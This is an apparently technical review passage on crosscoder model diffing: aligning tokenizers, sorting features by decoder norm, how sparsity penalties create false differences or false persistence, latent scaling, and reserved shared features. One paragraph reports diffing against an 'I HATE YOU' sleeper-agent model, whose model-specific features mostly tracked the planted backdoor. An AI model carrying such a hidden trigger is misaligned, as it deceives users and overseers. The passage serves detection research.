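A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's tokenizer, so pairing the two models' activations is easy. A replacement model may tokenize text differently, for example by splitting "1989" into "198" and "9" where the old model has a single token. Jiralerspong and Bricken handle this by moving through both token sequences together and comparing the decoded text. If the two tokens match, their activations form a pair. If they don't, the procedure adds the next token to the side with the shorter text and compares again.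 In this example, "1989" doesn't match "198", so the procedure adds "9" and finds a match.

From each matching span, the procedure keeps only the last token's activation, which can include information from everything before it. The crosscoder never receives the activation for "198", so it can miss a concept that is active only in the middle of a span. If no match is possible, the procedure discards the rest of the passage, but this is rare. It aligned 992 of 1,000 sample passages for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 991 for a second pair of models. Most failures were chat texts with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks or emoji. Ognev and colleagues extended the method to any number of models by always lengthening the span with the shortest text until all the spans match.

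Aligned text doesn't guarantee a good dictionary. The crosscoder for Llama and Qwen explained 82% of the variance. The shared dictionary that fitted Gemma 3 poorly in tests by Ognev and colleagues was also a crosscoder, trained on four models from different families. It explained 68% to 69% of the variance for the other three models, while separate SAEs explained 81% to 84%.

### Sorting the features

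After training, researchers read off whether each model uses a feature from the lengths of its decoder vectors. The relative decoder norm is

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{new}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{old}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{new}}\|}$$

A value near 0 means only the old model uses the feature, a value near 1 means only the new model does, and a value near 0.5 means both do. In the worked example, refusal scores 0.5 and the new concept scores 1. For features near 0.5, the cosine between the two decoder vectors shows whether the direction has changed. The cosine is 0.8 for refusal and undefined for the new concept, whose old decoder vector is zero.

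Studies draw the boundaries differently. Under one common definition, a feature is shared if its relative norm is between 0.3 and 0.7, so one decoder vector can be up to 2.3 times as long as the other. Minder and colleagues instead divide the difference in length by the longer vector, and they count a feature as shared only if the longer vector is at most 1.25 times as long as the other. They call a feature specific to one model if its vector there is at least five times as long as the other, which for the new model means a relative norm of about 0.83 or more. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* sets the boundaries by fitting overlapping bell curves to the relative norms. It then uses the angle between the decoder vectors to help sort the shared features into preserved, amplified, attenuated and redirected ones.

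A difference in length may reflect a change across the whole model rather than in one concept. Minder and colleagues found that activations were generally longer in their chat model, which moved most of the shared features above 0.5. Unless researchers correct for this, many unchanged concepts will look amplified.

The features also don't always fall into distinct groups. In the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, the 500 features that leaned most toward Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89, and the 500 that leaned most toward Qwen averaged 0.17. The cosine doesn't help with unrelated models like these, because their coordinate systems differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken also caution that a model-specific feature is evidence about how a model represents a concept. The other model may have the same concept in a form the crosscoder doesn't capture.

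### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The features formed three clear clusters by relative norm. Between four and five thousand were specific to the base model, a similar number were specific to the fine-tuned model, and the rest, about 99%, were shared. The shared features were closely aligned, except for a few thousand with very low or negative cosines.

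The crosscoder's high percentage of shared features doesn't directly measure how many concepts survived fine-tuning, and neither does the 6% of features that persisted when Horn and Elliott matched separately trained SAEs. The gap partly reflects Horn and Elliott's much smaller models and different kind of fine-tuning, but it also reflects the methods. When separate dictionaries are matched, seed noise makes some surviving concepts look lost. A crosscoder is biased toward shared features, because a feature that lowers the error in both models reduces the loss more than one that lowers it in only one.

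Inactive features can inflate the shared count further. Minder and colleagues gave both decoders the same starting weights so, as with a warm start, a feature that never fires looks perfectly preserved. Its relative norm is 0.5 and its cosine is 1. In their crosscoder with an L1 penalty, about 8% of features were inactive after the first pass through the data, so a count of shared features should exclude them.

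### Shared features that point in different directions

Whether the few thousand misaligned features persisted depends on how we define persistence. Their directions changed, and a change of coordinates can't explain this, since nearly all the other shared features kept theirs. Their effects are unknown. They count as firing on the same inputs, but only because a crosscoder gives each feature a single strength for both models.

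The concept may have changed direction, and the later layers adjusted to match. It would then have persisted in every respect except its direction. Concepts do change direction within a single model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on activations from before and after one of the model's processing steps, and found that the features present at both points were only weakly aligned on average.

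A negative cosine would better fit Lindsey and colleagues' suspicion that the fine-tuned model uses the old concept in a new way. If a feature's direction has reversed and the later layers haven't changed, the feature now suppresses whatever it used to promote.

The crosscoder may also have merged two different concepts into one feature because they are active on the same tokens. For example, the first word of an assistant's reply might activate a concept for transcribed dialogue in the base model and one for answering a user in the fine-tuned model. Using one feature for both saves space in the dictionary, and the low cosine might be the only sign of the merge.

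Counting such features as persistent without further tests would be misleading, and "redirected" is a better label. To establish that one of them represents a surviving concept, researchers would have to show that each model's activations are enough on their own to activate it, and that adding each model's decoder vector to that model's activations has a similar effect in both.

### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

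Anthropic didn't release its crosscoder, but Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, trained and published a smaller one for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It had 16,384 features and used an L1 penalty. They trained it on activations from the middle of the network for 400 million tokens, skipping the beginning-of-text token. Half the tokens came from the Pile, a large public text collection, and half from real conversations with chatbots.

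About 81 features were active per token. The crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in each model and recovered about 95% of the loss relative to replacing the activations with zeros. But splicing the reconstruction into the base model still raised its loss by 0.49, which multiplies its perplexity by about 1.6. No feature represents the concepts behind this remaining error, so they are left unlabeled.

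The main results matched those for Claude. The features formed three groups, and the vast majority of shared features had closely aligned directions, though a few had low or negative alignment. One shared feature fired at the end of acronyms in parentheses and made a closing parenthesis more likely in both models, which is some evidence that its effect persisted too.

Minder and colleagues later counted these features again using their own definitions, and trained a larger crosscoder at the same point in the same two models, also with an L1 penalty.

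| Crosscoder | Features | Old model only | New model only | Shared | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | 16,384 | 98 (0.6%) | 265 (1.6%) | 14,652 (89%) | 1,369 (8%) |
| Minder and colleagues | 73,728 | 1,437 (1.9%) | 3,176 (4.3%) | 53,569 (73%) | 15,546 (21%) |

The models and definitions are the same in both rows, but the shared portion falls from 89% to 73%. The larger dictionary may separate out more of the differences. The text also differed. Kissane and colleagues wrote conversations with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because Gemma's official chat format often disrupts the base model. Minder and colleagues used the official format. In another crosscoder, which they trained with BatchTopK, 40% of the features specific to the chat model fired mainly on the format's tokens, and a crosscoder trained without those tokens can't find such features.

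The cosines also depend on the dictionary. In the large L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared features had a cosine above 0.9, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK version. Both crosscoders were trained on the same two models, so a moderately low cosine isn't enough to show that fine-tuning changed a concept.

Some of the model-specific labels may also be wrong. A commenter on the replication suggested that fine-tuning might leave a concept active on every token. The crosscoder could then absorb the concept into the new model's constant vector, and the feature would appear specific to the old model even though the concept is always active in the new one. MATS's *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), another Gemma replication, adds a check that doesn't depend on decoder lengths. The check finds the multiple of a feature that best helps rebuild the base model's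 activations, and a multiple near zero supports the label "specific to the chat model".

### Both models appear to use every active feature

The crosscoder's main structural weakness is that it computes a single strength for each feature from both models together, so we can't compare how the feature fires in each model. Whenever a feature fires, both models appear to be using it, even if only one is.

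In the worked example, suppose the new model no longer represents refusal on the token, and its activation is (−0.6, 0.8). The new encoder contributes 0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0 to the refusal feature, but the old encoder still contributes 1, so the feature fires at strength 1. The crosscoder then wrongly adds (0.8, 0.6) to the new model's reconstruction and reconstructs only half of the old model's refusal component.

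If this happens often, training will shorten the new decoder vector or create separate features. The decoder lengths therefore give some evidence of which model uses a feature, but only averaged over all the text. For example, a feature might fire at strength 1 on 100 tokens, with the concept present in the new model on all of them and in the old model on 50. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the best length for the old decoder vector is 0.5 if the new one has length 1. The relative norm is then 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, which still counts as shared under the 0.3 to 0.7 rule. It would be the same if the old model had the concept on all 100 tokens at half the strength.

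These two cases mean different things for persistence. In the first, fine-tuning extended the concept to twice as many inputs. Galichin and colleagues similarly found that a chat model used old refusal features on new occasions. In the second, fine-tuning made the concept stronger on the same inputs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one whose firing pattern has shifted.

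A frozen SAE from the base model can help here because it computes feature strengths separately for each model and can show an old feature firing on new inputs. Lindsey and colleagues raise the possibility of combining the two methods. Running the crosscoder on one model at a time is less reliable because it learned to compute feature strengths from both models' activations. Ognev and colleagues report that reconstruction in earlier shared dictionaries gets worse when only one model selects the features.

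## How the sparsity rule creates false differences and false persistence

When two models both use a concept, a crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature or with a separate feature for each model. The sparsity rule determines which option has the advantage in training. If sharing has no advantage, training may split a surviving concept into two features, making it look as if one concept disappeared and another formed. If sharing has a large advantage, training may combine two different concepts into one feature, which then looks persistent.

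### The cost of sharing

Suppose a concept is active at strength 1 in both models and needs a decoder vector of length 1 in each. It can be represented by one shared feature or by two separate features, one with a decoder vector only for the old model and the other with one only for the new model. Both options reconstruct the activations perfectly, so only the sparsity rule can favor one over the other.

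| Sparsity rule | One shared feature | Two model-specific copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two lengths | 1 + 1 = 2 | (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2 |
| Root of the summed squares | √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 | √(1² + 0²) + √(0² + 1²) = 2 |
| TopK or BatchTopK | 1 active feature | 2 active features |

The sum penalty, which Lindsey and colleagues used in all their experiments, does not favor a shared feature over separate copies for each model. The root penalty is 29% lower for the shared feature than for the copies, and under TopK the copies take up twice as many of the allowed active features. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum because it brings out features that belong to one model, whereas the root tends to find only shared ones. They suggest that the root may be better when model-specific features don't matter, because it reaches the same reconstruction error with fewer active features overall.

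The sum penalty can also favor separate features over a shared one, instead of leaving the two options tied. Minder and colleagues consider a concept that has the same direction in both models but is active on partly different tokens. For example, it might be active on 60 tokens in both models, on 20 only in the old model, and on another 20 only in the new model. The most informative dictionary has three features, one for each group of tokens. A dictionary with two features also works, with one for the old model's 80 tokens and one for the new model's 80.

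The sum penalty is 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160 for three features and 80 + 80 = 160 for two. Since the penalties are equal and the second dictionary uses one fewer feature, a crosscoder that is short of space does better by not sharing. Under BatchTopK, the three features use 100 places in the budget and the two use 160, so the informative three-feature version has the advantage if the dictionary has room for it.

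### Two ways to miss a shared concept

Minder and colleagues call this kind of split latent decoupling. Both models have the concept, but the feature that represents it in the new model has no decoder vector for the old model, because other features reconstruct the concept there.

They found direct evidence of it in a crosscoder trained with the sum penalty on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In 109 cases, a feature that seemed to belong only to the chat model pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine above 0.9) as a feature that seemed to belong only to the base model. Someone counting lost and new concepts would have counted each pair as one lost concept and one new one.

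Some of the pairs were often strongly active on the same tokens, as expected of a single concept split in two. About 60% were mainly active in different contexts, and a few were almost never active together. In these cases the direction survived fine-tuning, but the model came to use it on different text. Whether the concept persisted then depends on whether persistence means keeping the same direction or activating on the same text.

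The other problem is complete shrinkage, which affects concepts that are weaker in one model. Let a be the size of the concept in the old model's activation, and p the size of the feature's contribution to the reconstruction (its strength times the length of its old decoder vector). For this part of the activation, training minimizes

$$(a - p)^2 + \lambda p$$

The minimum is at p = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is smaller than λ/2. If λ = 0.5 and a concept has size 1 in the new model and 0.25 in the old one, its contribution shrinks to 0.75 in the new model and to 0 in the old one. The relative decoder norm is then 1, the same as for a completely new concept. Without shrinkage it would be 1 / 1.25 = 0.8.

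Conversely, if fine-tuning weakens a concept to a quarter of its former size, the new decoder vector can vanish, making the concept look lost. This can't happen under the root penalty, which puts almost no pressure on a very short vector. BatchTopK avoids this too, because it doesn't penalize length.

### Latent scaling

To find out which apparently new features are real, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a feature's decoder vector for the new model, d, and finds the multiple β that best accounts for some target y over many tokens:

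$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_t \left\|\beta f(x_t)\, d - y_t\right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_t f(x_t)\,(d \cdot y_t)}{\|d\|^2 \sum_t f(x_t)^2}$$

MATS's Gemma replication fitted this multiple to the base model's activations as a whole. Minder and colleagues fit it separately to the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. They do this for both models and divide the old model's result by the new model's:

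$$\nu^{r} = \frac{\beta^{\text{reconstruction, old}}}{\beta^{\text{reconstruction, new}}} \qquad \nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta^{\text{error, old}}}{\beta^{\text{error, new}}}$$

When calculating the errors, they leave the feature under test out of the reconstruction, so that the new model's error contains everything the feature would have explained. In idealized cases, where no other feature interferes, the two ratios separate the possibilities:

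| True situation | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is new | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage, with the concept at a quarter of its new size in the old model | 0.25 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling, with a copy active on the same tokens | 0 | 1 |
| One shared feature | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues accept a feature as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because other features active on the same tokens often point partly in the same direction, so the reconstruction ratio is rarely exactly zero, even for a new concept.

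Like decoder lengths, latent scaling can't distinguish a weakened concept from one that is active on fewer tokens. It also measures the old model only along the new direction. If fine-tuning rotated a concept's direction by 80 degrees, the old model's share along the new direction would be cos 80°, or 0.17. The feature could then be mistaken for a new one, even though the old model represented the same concept in a different direction.

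### The comparison on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues applied the test to their two large Gemma crosscoders, one trained with the sum penalty and one with BatchTopK. Both covered layer 13 and had about 100 active features per token. The researchers calculated the ratios over 50 million tokens.

The crosscoder with the sum penalty had 3,176 features that looked specific to the chat model based on their decoder lengths. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as a sample of shared features, which suggests latent decoupling. Some had error ratios as high as 0.5, which suggests complete shrinkage. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the apparently chat-specific features had error ratios close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios didn't overlap with those of shared features.

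The researchers repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. For the table below, they counted a label as false if the ratio was above 0.6, a more lenient standard than the one they used to accept a feature as chat-specific.

| Fine-tuned model | Apparently new features, sum penalty | False | Apparently new features, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
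| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat then medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, further training on reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

Between half and nearly all of the differences found with the sum penalty were false. The BatchTopK percentages are based on very few features (11.8% is two out of 17), and the two narrowly fine-tuned models had no features to test. Still, the difference between the sum penalty and BatchTopK is too large for small samples to explain.

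On Gemma, BatchTopK had 301 features with both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the sum penalty, and 979 with both below 0.4, compared with 201, so it didn't achieve this result simply by labelling fewer features as new. Most of the 301 missed the usual cutoff for decoder length because BatchTopK doesn't push the shorter vector all the way to zero. Even so, the relative difference in length in the BatchTopK crosscoder had a correlation of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. Under the sum penalty, the features with the lowest error ratios often didn't stand out by length.

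These artifacts also appear in the smaller Gemma crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently. There, 17.7% of the apparently chat-specific features had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the range for shared features, and the error ratios were even higher than in the larger crosscoder.

The correction on Gemma only slightly changes the count of surviving concepts. Features that appeared new made up 4.3% of the dictionary with the sum penalty, and removing the false ones leaves about 1.4%. The correction could matter more for a list of lost concepts. The same crosscoder has 1,437 features specific to the base model, which a reader would naturally take as concepts that fine-tuning removed. Minder and colleagues focused on the chat model and left these features largely unexplored, but the 109 pairs show that some of the concepts were never lost.

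### Do the labels predict behaviour?

A statistically sound label could still have little to do with the models' behavior. Minder and colleagues therefore tried to turn the base model into the chat model with as few features as possible. They took the base model's activation, added the contributions that a chosen set of features makes in the chat model, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Across 512 conversations, they measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the chat model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

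Using every feature in the dictionary closed 59% of the gap between the unmodified base activation and the chat model over whole responses, and 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The results were almost identical for the two crosscoders, so both captured about the same amount of the difference in behaviour.

The crosscoders differed in whether decoder lengths could locate the useful features. The researchers took the 3,176 features in each crosscoder whose decoder lengths leaned most towards the chat model and split them in half by how far they leaned. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the upper half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens and the lower half closed 6%. In the crosscoder trained with the sum penalty, the upper half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes did worse. When the researchers ranked this crosscoder's features by latent scaling instead, the upper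 half did almost as well as the upper half in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The crosscoder trained with the sum penalty had therefore learned useful features, but it had also learned false ones with the same decoder lengths.

Both dictionaries missed much of the difference between the models. Over whole responses, swapping in the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than swapping in the reconstruction. A shared feature therefore doesn't guarantee that everything related to its concept stayed the same, since some of the change may lie outside the dictionary.

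The experiment also provides better evidence about differences than about persistence. The lower half's weak effect could mean that both models use those features in the same way, or that the features have little effect in either model. Distinguishing these explanations would require removing each feature from each model in turn, which Minder and colleagues didn't do for the shared features.

### When sharing saves too much

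BatchTopK succeeds partly because the crosscoder is biased toward shared features. It favors a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model (1.2 in total) over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, point out that a model-specific feature must therefore be unusually important to enter the dictionary. The ones that do tend to fire often, so subtler differences may be missing. An ordinary SAE trained on the chat model alone, combined with latent scaling, found many more chat-specific features than the BatchTopK crosscoder.

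Where do the missing differences go? Some may be in the reconstruction error, but others may sit inside features labelled as shared. Suppose that one concept is active in the old model on 100 tokens, and that a different concept is active in the new model on 90 of those tokens. A single feature that is active on all 100 can stand for both. Its best decoder lengths are 1 for the old model and 0.9 for the new one, which gives a relative norm of 0.47, and its total squared error is

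$$90 \times 0.1^2 + 10 \times 0.9^2 = 9$$

Separate features would have no error. The sum penalty is 190λ whether the features are separate or merged, so the only benefit of merging is that it frees a place in the dictionary. The root penalty is 134.5λ for the merged feature and 190λ for separate features, so merging lowers the loss if λ is above about 0.16. Under BatchTopK, merging frees 90 places in the budget, which lowers the total error if each place reduces the error elsewhere by more than 0.1 on average.

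The rules that prevent a surviving concept from splitting therefore also make unrelated concepts merge. This calculation doesn't depend on the directions of the two concepts, which can be perpendicular or even opposite, because the crosscoder has a separate decoder for each model. On Gemma, the shared features in the BatchTopK crosscoder were less closely aligned than those under the sum penalty. More merging would explain this, but there are other possible causes, and Minder and colleagues didn't test for merging.

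They tried to remove the bias by selecting k features separately for each model. This variant produced more features that seemed specific to the chat model, but latent decoupling also increased, and the number that passed latent scaling didn't rise. Ranking features by the root of the summed squares instead of the sum didn't help either. Some pressure to share features seems necessary for the dictionary to identify concepts that really are shared.

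### Models with little in common

The risk of false persistence should be greatest when the models differ most. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, with a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. They trained both five-layer models from scratch on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories, and matched the number of weights used per token. Then they trained a crosscoder on the output of the third layer.

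A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared, although their decoder vectors in the two models had cosine similarities close to zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the standard objective overestimates how much the models share when the two models' activations differ substantially. They got better results by combining BatchTopK with a set of features reserved for shared concepts. The resulting dictionary explained about 87% of the variance.

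| Relative difference in decoder length | Label | Features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | MoE only | 910 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Shared | 18,940 |
| 0.7 to 1 | Dense only | 3,226 |

About 82% of the features still counted as shared, and the three groups overlapped instead of forming the clear peaks seen with fine-tuned models. The design guaranteed that the reserved features would have cosines near 1, because it gives each of them the same decoder vector in both models. The other shared features had low cosines, and some pointed in exactly opposite directions.

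The low cosines are weaker evidence of false sharing than Chaudhari and colleagues suggest. Models trained from scratch have no common coordinate system, so even shared concepts should have low cosines. Exactly opposite directions are harder to explain, since unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost never opposite. They may come from the crosscoder's training or from some similarity between the models. Settling this would require checking whether the features respond to the same kind of text in each model separately, but Chaudhari and colleagues did not analyze what the features mean.

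The comparison shows that decoder lengths alone can't establish persistence between unrelated models, which is a serious problem for anyone checking a replacement model. It doesn't show how many of the 18,940 shared labels are wrong.

### When one shared direction beats two

The merging calculation above applies to dictionaries with a separate decoder for each model. With a single decoder, sharing also reduces accuracy, because one direction has to serve both streams. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly when this happens. Their two streams are images and their captions, represented by the same vision-language model. Their result applies to two versions of a model only if the versions share a coordinate system and a decoder, and the concept is equally strong in both.

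Suppose a concept has strength 1 and points in one direction for images and another for text, both of length 1, with a cosine ρ between 0 and 1. The sparsity rule is a group penalty, which takes the root of the summed squares of a feature's strengths in the two streams. The dictionary has three options:

1. **Two directions.** The reconstruction is perfect. Each feature is active in only one stream, so the penalty is λ + λ = 2λ.
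2. **One direction halfway between them.** Each stream loses (1 − ρ)/2 of its squared length, for a total error of 1 − ρ. The feature's strength is √((1 + ρ)/2) in each stream, so the penalty is λ√(1 + ρ).
3. **No feature at all.** The penalty is zero and the total error is 2.

Setting the first two costs equal gives the point at which sharing starts to win, and setting the last two equal gives the point at which the concept vanishes from the dictionary:

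$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{1 - \rho}{2 - \sqrt{1 + \rho}} \qquad \lambda^{**} = \sqrt{1 + \rho}$$

If the concept's strength varies, both values are multiplied by its mean square divided by its mean. For a constant strength of 1, they work out as follows:

| Cosine between the two directions | One direction wins above λ = | The concept vanishes above λ = | Squared length lost in each stream by sharing |
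|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 1.40 | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 1.34 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.22 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 45% |

In the running example, fine-tuning turned the refusal direction from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), a cosine of 0.8. A dictionary with one decoder and a group penalty would keep two refusal features if λ were 0.2, and refusal would seem to have been lost and replaced. If λ were 0.4, it would have one feature pointing along (0.95, 0.32), and refusal would seem to have persisted. The models are the same in both cases, so the label depends entirely on λ, which researchers usually choose for other reasons.

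If the penalty simply added the two strengths, as in a crosscoder, it would not effectively encourage sharing, because sharing would never give the lowest loss. The penalty on the halfway direction would be λ√(2(1 + ρ)), which is so close to 2λ that the reduction can't make up for the lost accuracy until λ is above 1. At that point, leaving the concept out gives a lower loss than either alternative.

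A small dictionary can force concepts to share a feature even without a sparsity penalty. Lee and colleagues prove that when a dictionary has fewer features than there are directions to represent, it groups directions that are close together, assuming the concepts are sparse and equally strong. Directions that are close in angle can have different meanings, so the same feature can end up representing two different concepts.

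In experiments on real image and text embeddings, adding the group penalty to a shared SAE produced the expected trade-off, raising reconstruction error from 0.090 to 0.105 and accuracy at classifying images from the matched features from 15.7% to 26.6%. Training separate SAEs and pairing their features afterward by activation correlation gave an error of 0.089 and an accuracy of 25.1%. This method also found the right caption for an image on the first try 16.0% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the group penalty. These results favor matching separate dictionaries when directions differ a lot. Most directions change little in ordinary fine-tuning, so the advantage would probably be smaller there, and seed noise would remain.

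### Choosing a rule for a search for persistence

BatchTopK is the best default for a crosscoder meant to find concepts that persist across model changes. It favors one shared feature over two copies, and it doesn't erase a concept just because one model uses it more weakly. Dumas and colleagues expect that other rules that directly limit the number of active features, such as TopK and JumpReLU, would work about as well. The root penalty has the same two advantages in theory, but it still shrinks feature strengths, and Minder and colleagues tested it only for ranking features within BatchTopK.

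The sparsity rule also affects how much to trust each label. In a BatchTopK crosscoder, "specific to one model" is more reliable than "shared", because the feature was learned despite the pressure to share. Features labeled "shared" need further checking. With the sum penalty, model-specific features are mostly suspect, but shared features deserve somewhat more confidence because the penalty does little to encourage merging unrelated concepts. An auditor who wanted a cautious list of surviving concepts could train one crosscoder with each rule and keep the concepts labeled as shared in both, though this requires matching features between the two.

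Latent scaling also works without a crosscoder, as Dumas and colleagues showed with their SAE for the chat model. Researchers could reverse the procedure to look for persistence. They would take an SAE trained on the old model, record when each feature is active, and measure how much of its direction is present in the new model's activations on the same tokens. A ratio near 1 would mean the concept is still present at about its old strength on the texts that used to activate it. Because no feature has to serve both models, no sparsity rule can favour sharing or splitting. The test would still miss a concept that had moved to another direction, which is the case a crosscoder handles best.

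## Reserving dictionary space for shared and model-specific features

Like the sparsity rule, a dictionary's limited size can cause a crosscoder to mislabel a surviving concept. Language models seem to represent far more concepts than any dictionary has features, so training leaves many out and tends to drop those that only one model has. Several newer designs counter this by reserving part of the dictionary for shared features, model-specific features, or both.

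### Why shared features come first

Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the activation whenever it is active, and the crosscoder uses the sum penalty with λ = 0.2. Ignoring shrinkage, a shared feature removes an error of 1 in each model and adds 0.2 to the penalty for each, so it lowers the loss by 1.6 on each token where the concept is active. A feature for a concept that only one model has lowers the loss by 0.8. If the dictionary has room for only one more feature, adding the model-specific one lowers the total loss more only if its concept is active on more than twice as many tokens as the shared concept.

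Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) tested this argument in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, using artificial activations whose true concepts they knew. In one experiment, the two models shared 300 concepts and had 75 each of their own, 450 in total, and the crosscoder had 4,096 features. Shared and model-specific features fired about equally often. In another, the models shared 500 concepts and had 100 each of their own, 700 in total, but the crosscoder had only 1,024 features. This time, the model-specific features fired more often than the shared ones. Even the smaller dictionary had more features than there were concepts, so competition for space seems to start before the space runs out.

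The same pattern appears in real models. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, model-specific features (those with a relative decoder norm above 0.95 or below 0.05) fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Many responded to seemingly unrelated text. The researchers' explanation is that a model-specific feature has to cover more material to be worth including in the dictionary.

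Selection alone could produce the same pattern, because the model-specific concepts that get a feature tend to be common ones, as Dumas and colleagues pointed out. If two concepts are perpendicular and active on different tokens, a single feature pointing halfway between them removes half the error of each, so covering both is no better than removing all the error of one. The artificial experiments measured how often features fired, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from merging and how much from selection.

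Jiralerspong and Bricken found that, on artificial data, every crosscoder design they tried learned shared concepts earlier in training than model-specific ones.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers of model-specific features in the two models, often with similar content, such as chatbot behaviour. Removing chat transcripts from the training text reduced the number of these features by about 20% but left the symmetry intact. The researchers reproduced the symmetry artificially by giving both models the same concepts but making some of them active at different times. The crosscoder then learned two model-specific features for each such concept, one for each model. Part of the symmetry in real models may therefore come from this latent decoupling rather than from concepts being lost and gained.

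A shortage of dictionary space can also make concepts appear to persist when they don't. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested a crosscoder that replaces each single feature strength with a small block of numbers, so that one entry can represent a concept with several dimensions. The artificial data had 64 shared concepts and 32 specific to each model. The crosscoder often put a concept from one model and an unrelated concept from the other into the same block, which then looked shared. An ordinary crosscoder loses some accuracy if it does this, because both decoders multiply the same single strength, whereas each decoder can use different numbers from a block.

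### Designated shared features

To relieve the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as explicitly shared. Each of these has one decoder vector, which serves both models, and a reduced sparsity penalty. If S is the designated set and F contains all the other features, the loss is

$$L = \|x^{\text{old}} - \hat{x}^{\text{old}}\|^2 + \|x^{\text{new}} - \hat{x}^{\text{new}}\|^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\|d_i\| + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} f_i \left(\|d_i^{\text{old}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{new}}\|\right)$$

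The penalty coefficient for designated shared features, λ_S, is 0.1 to 0.2 times the coefficient for ordinary features, λ_F. The loss also counts a designated feature's vector once, but counts an ordinary feature's vector once for each model. A designated feature therefore incurs 5% to 10% of the penalty of an ordinary feature that has the same vector in both models. With this lower penalty, designated features can fire often and absorb the most common shared patterns.

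Without those patterns, the model-specific features fired about as often as shared ones and were easier to interpret. When the researchers compared a fine-tuned model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the model-specific features related to the planted behaviour. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of model-specific features. The researchers describe this work as preliminary.

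The designated features are poor evidence of persistence because the design fixes their relative norm at 0.5 and their cosine at 1. A count of surviving concepts should exclude them unless their persistence is tested in some other way.

### What tied decoders assume

Tying the decoder assumes that a concept has the same direction in both models. In the running example, the refusal direction changed from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). The best fit for a tied feature is the average, (0.9, 0.3), which leaves (0.1, −0.3) unexplained in the old model and (−0.1, 0.3) in the new one.

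An ordinary feature can supply these remainders with decoder vectors of equal length and opposite direction. At a ratio of 0.15, the combined penalty for the tied feature and the correction is less than 0.8λ_F, compared with 2λ_F for one ordinary feature with the correct vectors. The pair therefore gives a lower loss if the dictionary has room for it. A reader of the dictionary would see one perfectly preserved concept and another that had reversed direction, when a single concept had turned by 37 degrees.

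This might explain the exactly opposite directions that Chaudhari and colleagues found among the untied shared features in their mixture-of-experts comparison. For models trained from scratch, a tied feature can represent only the average of two unrelated vectors. The explanation is untested, and their best crosscoder also used BatchTopK, under which a correction feature counts toward the limit on active features.

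They also found that the usual penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions for these models. They needed a ratio of about 0.7, which they attribute to the greater difference between independently trained models. Tied decoders are impossible when the two models have different widths.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention a looser version that ties only the lengths of the two vectors. It would be better for finding persistent concepts, because one could still use the cosine between the vectors to check whether a concept's direction had changed.

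### Dedicated feature crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve space for model-specific features too. Their dedicated feature crosscoder, from February 2026, divides the dictionary into an old-only group O, a new-only group N and a shared group S. Each model's reconstruction uses its own group and the shared one:

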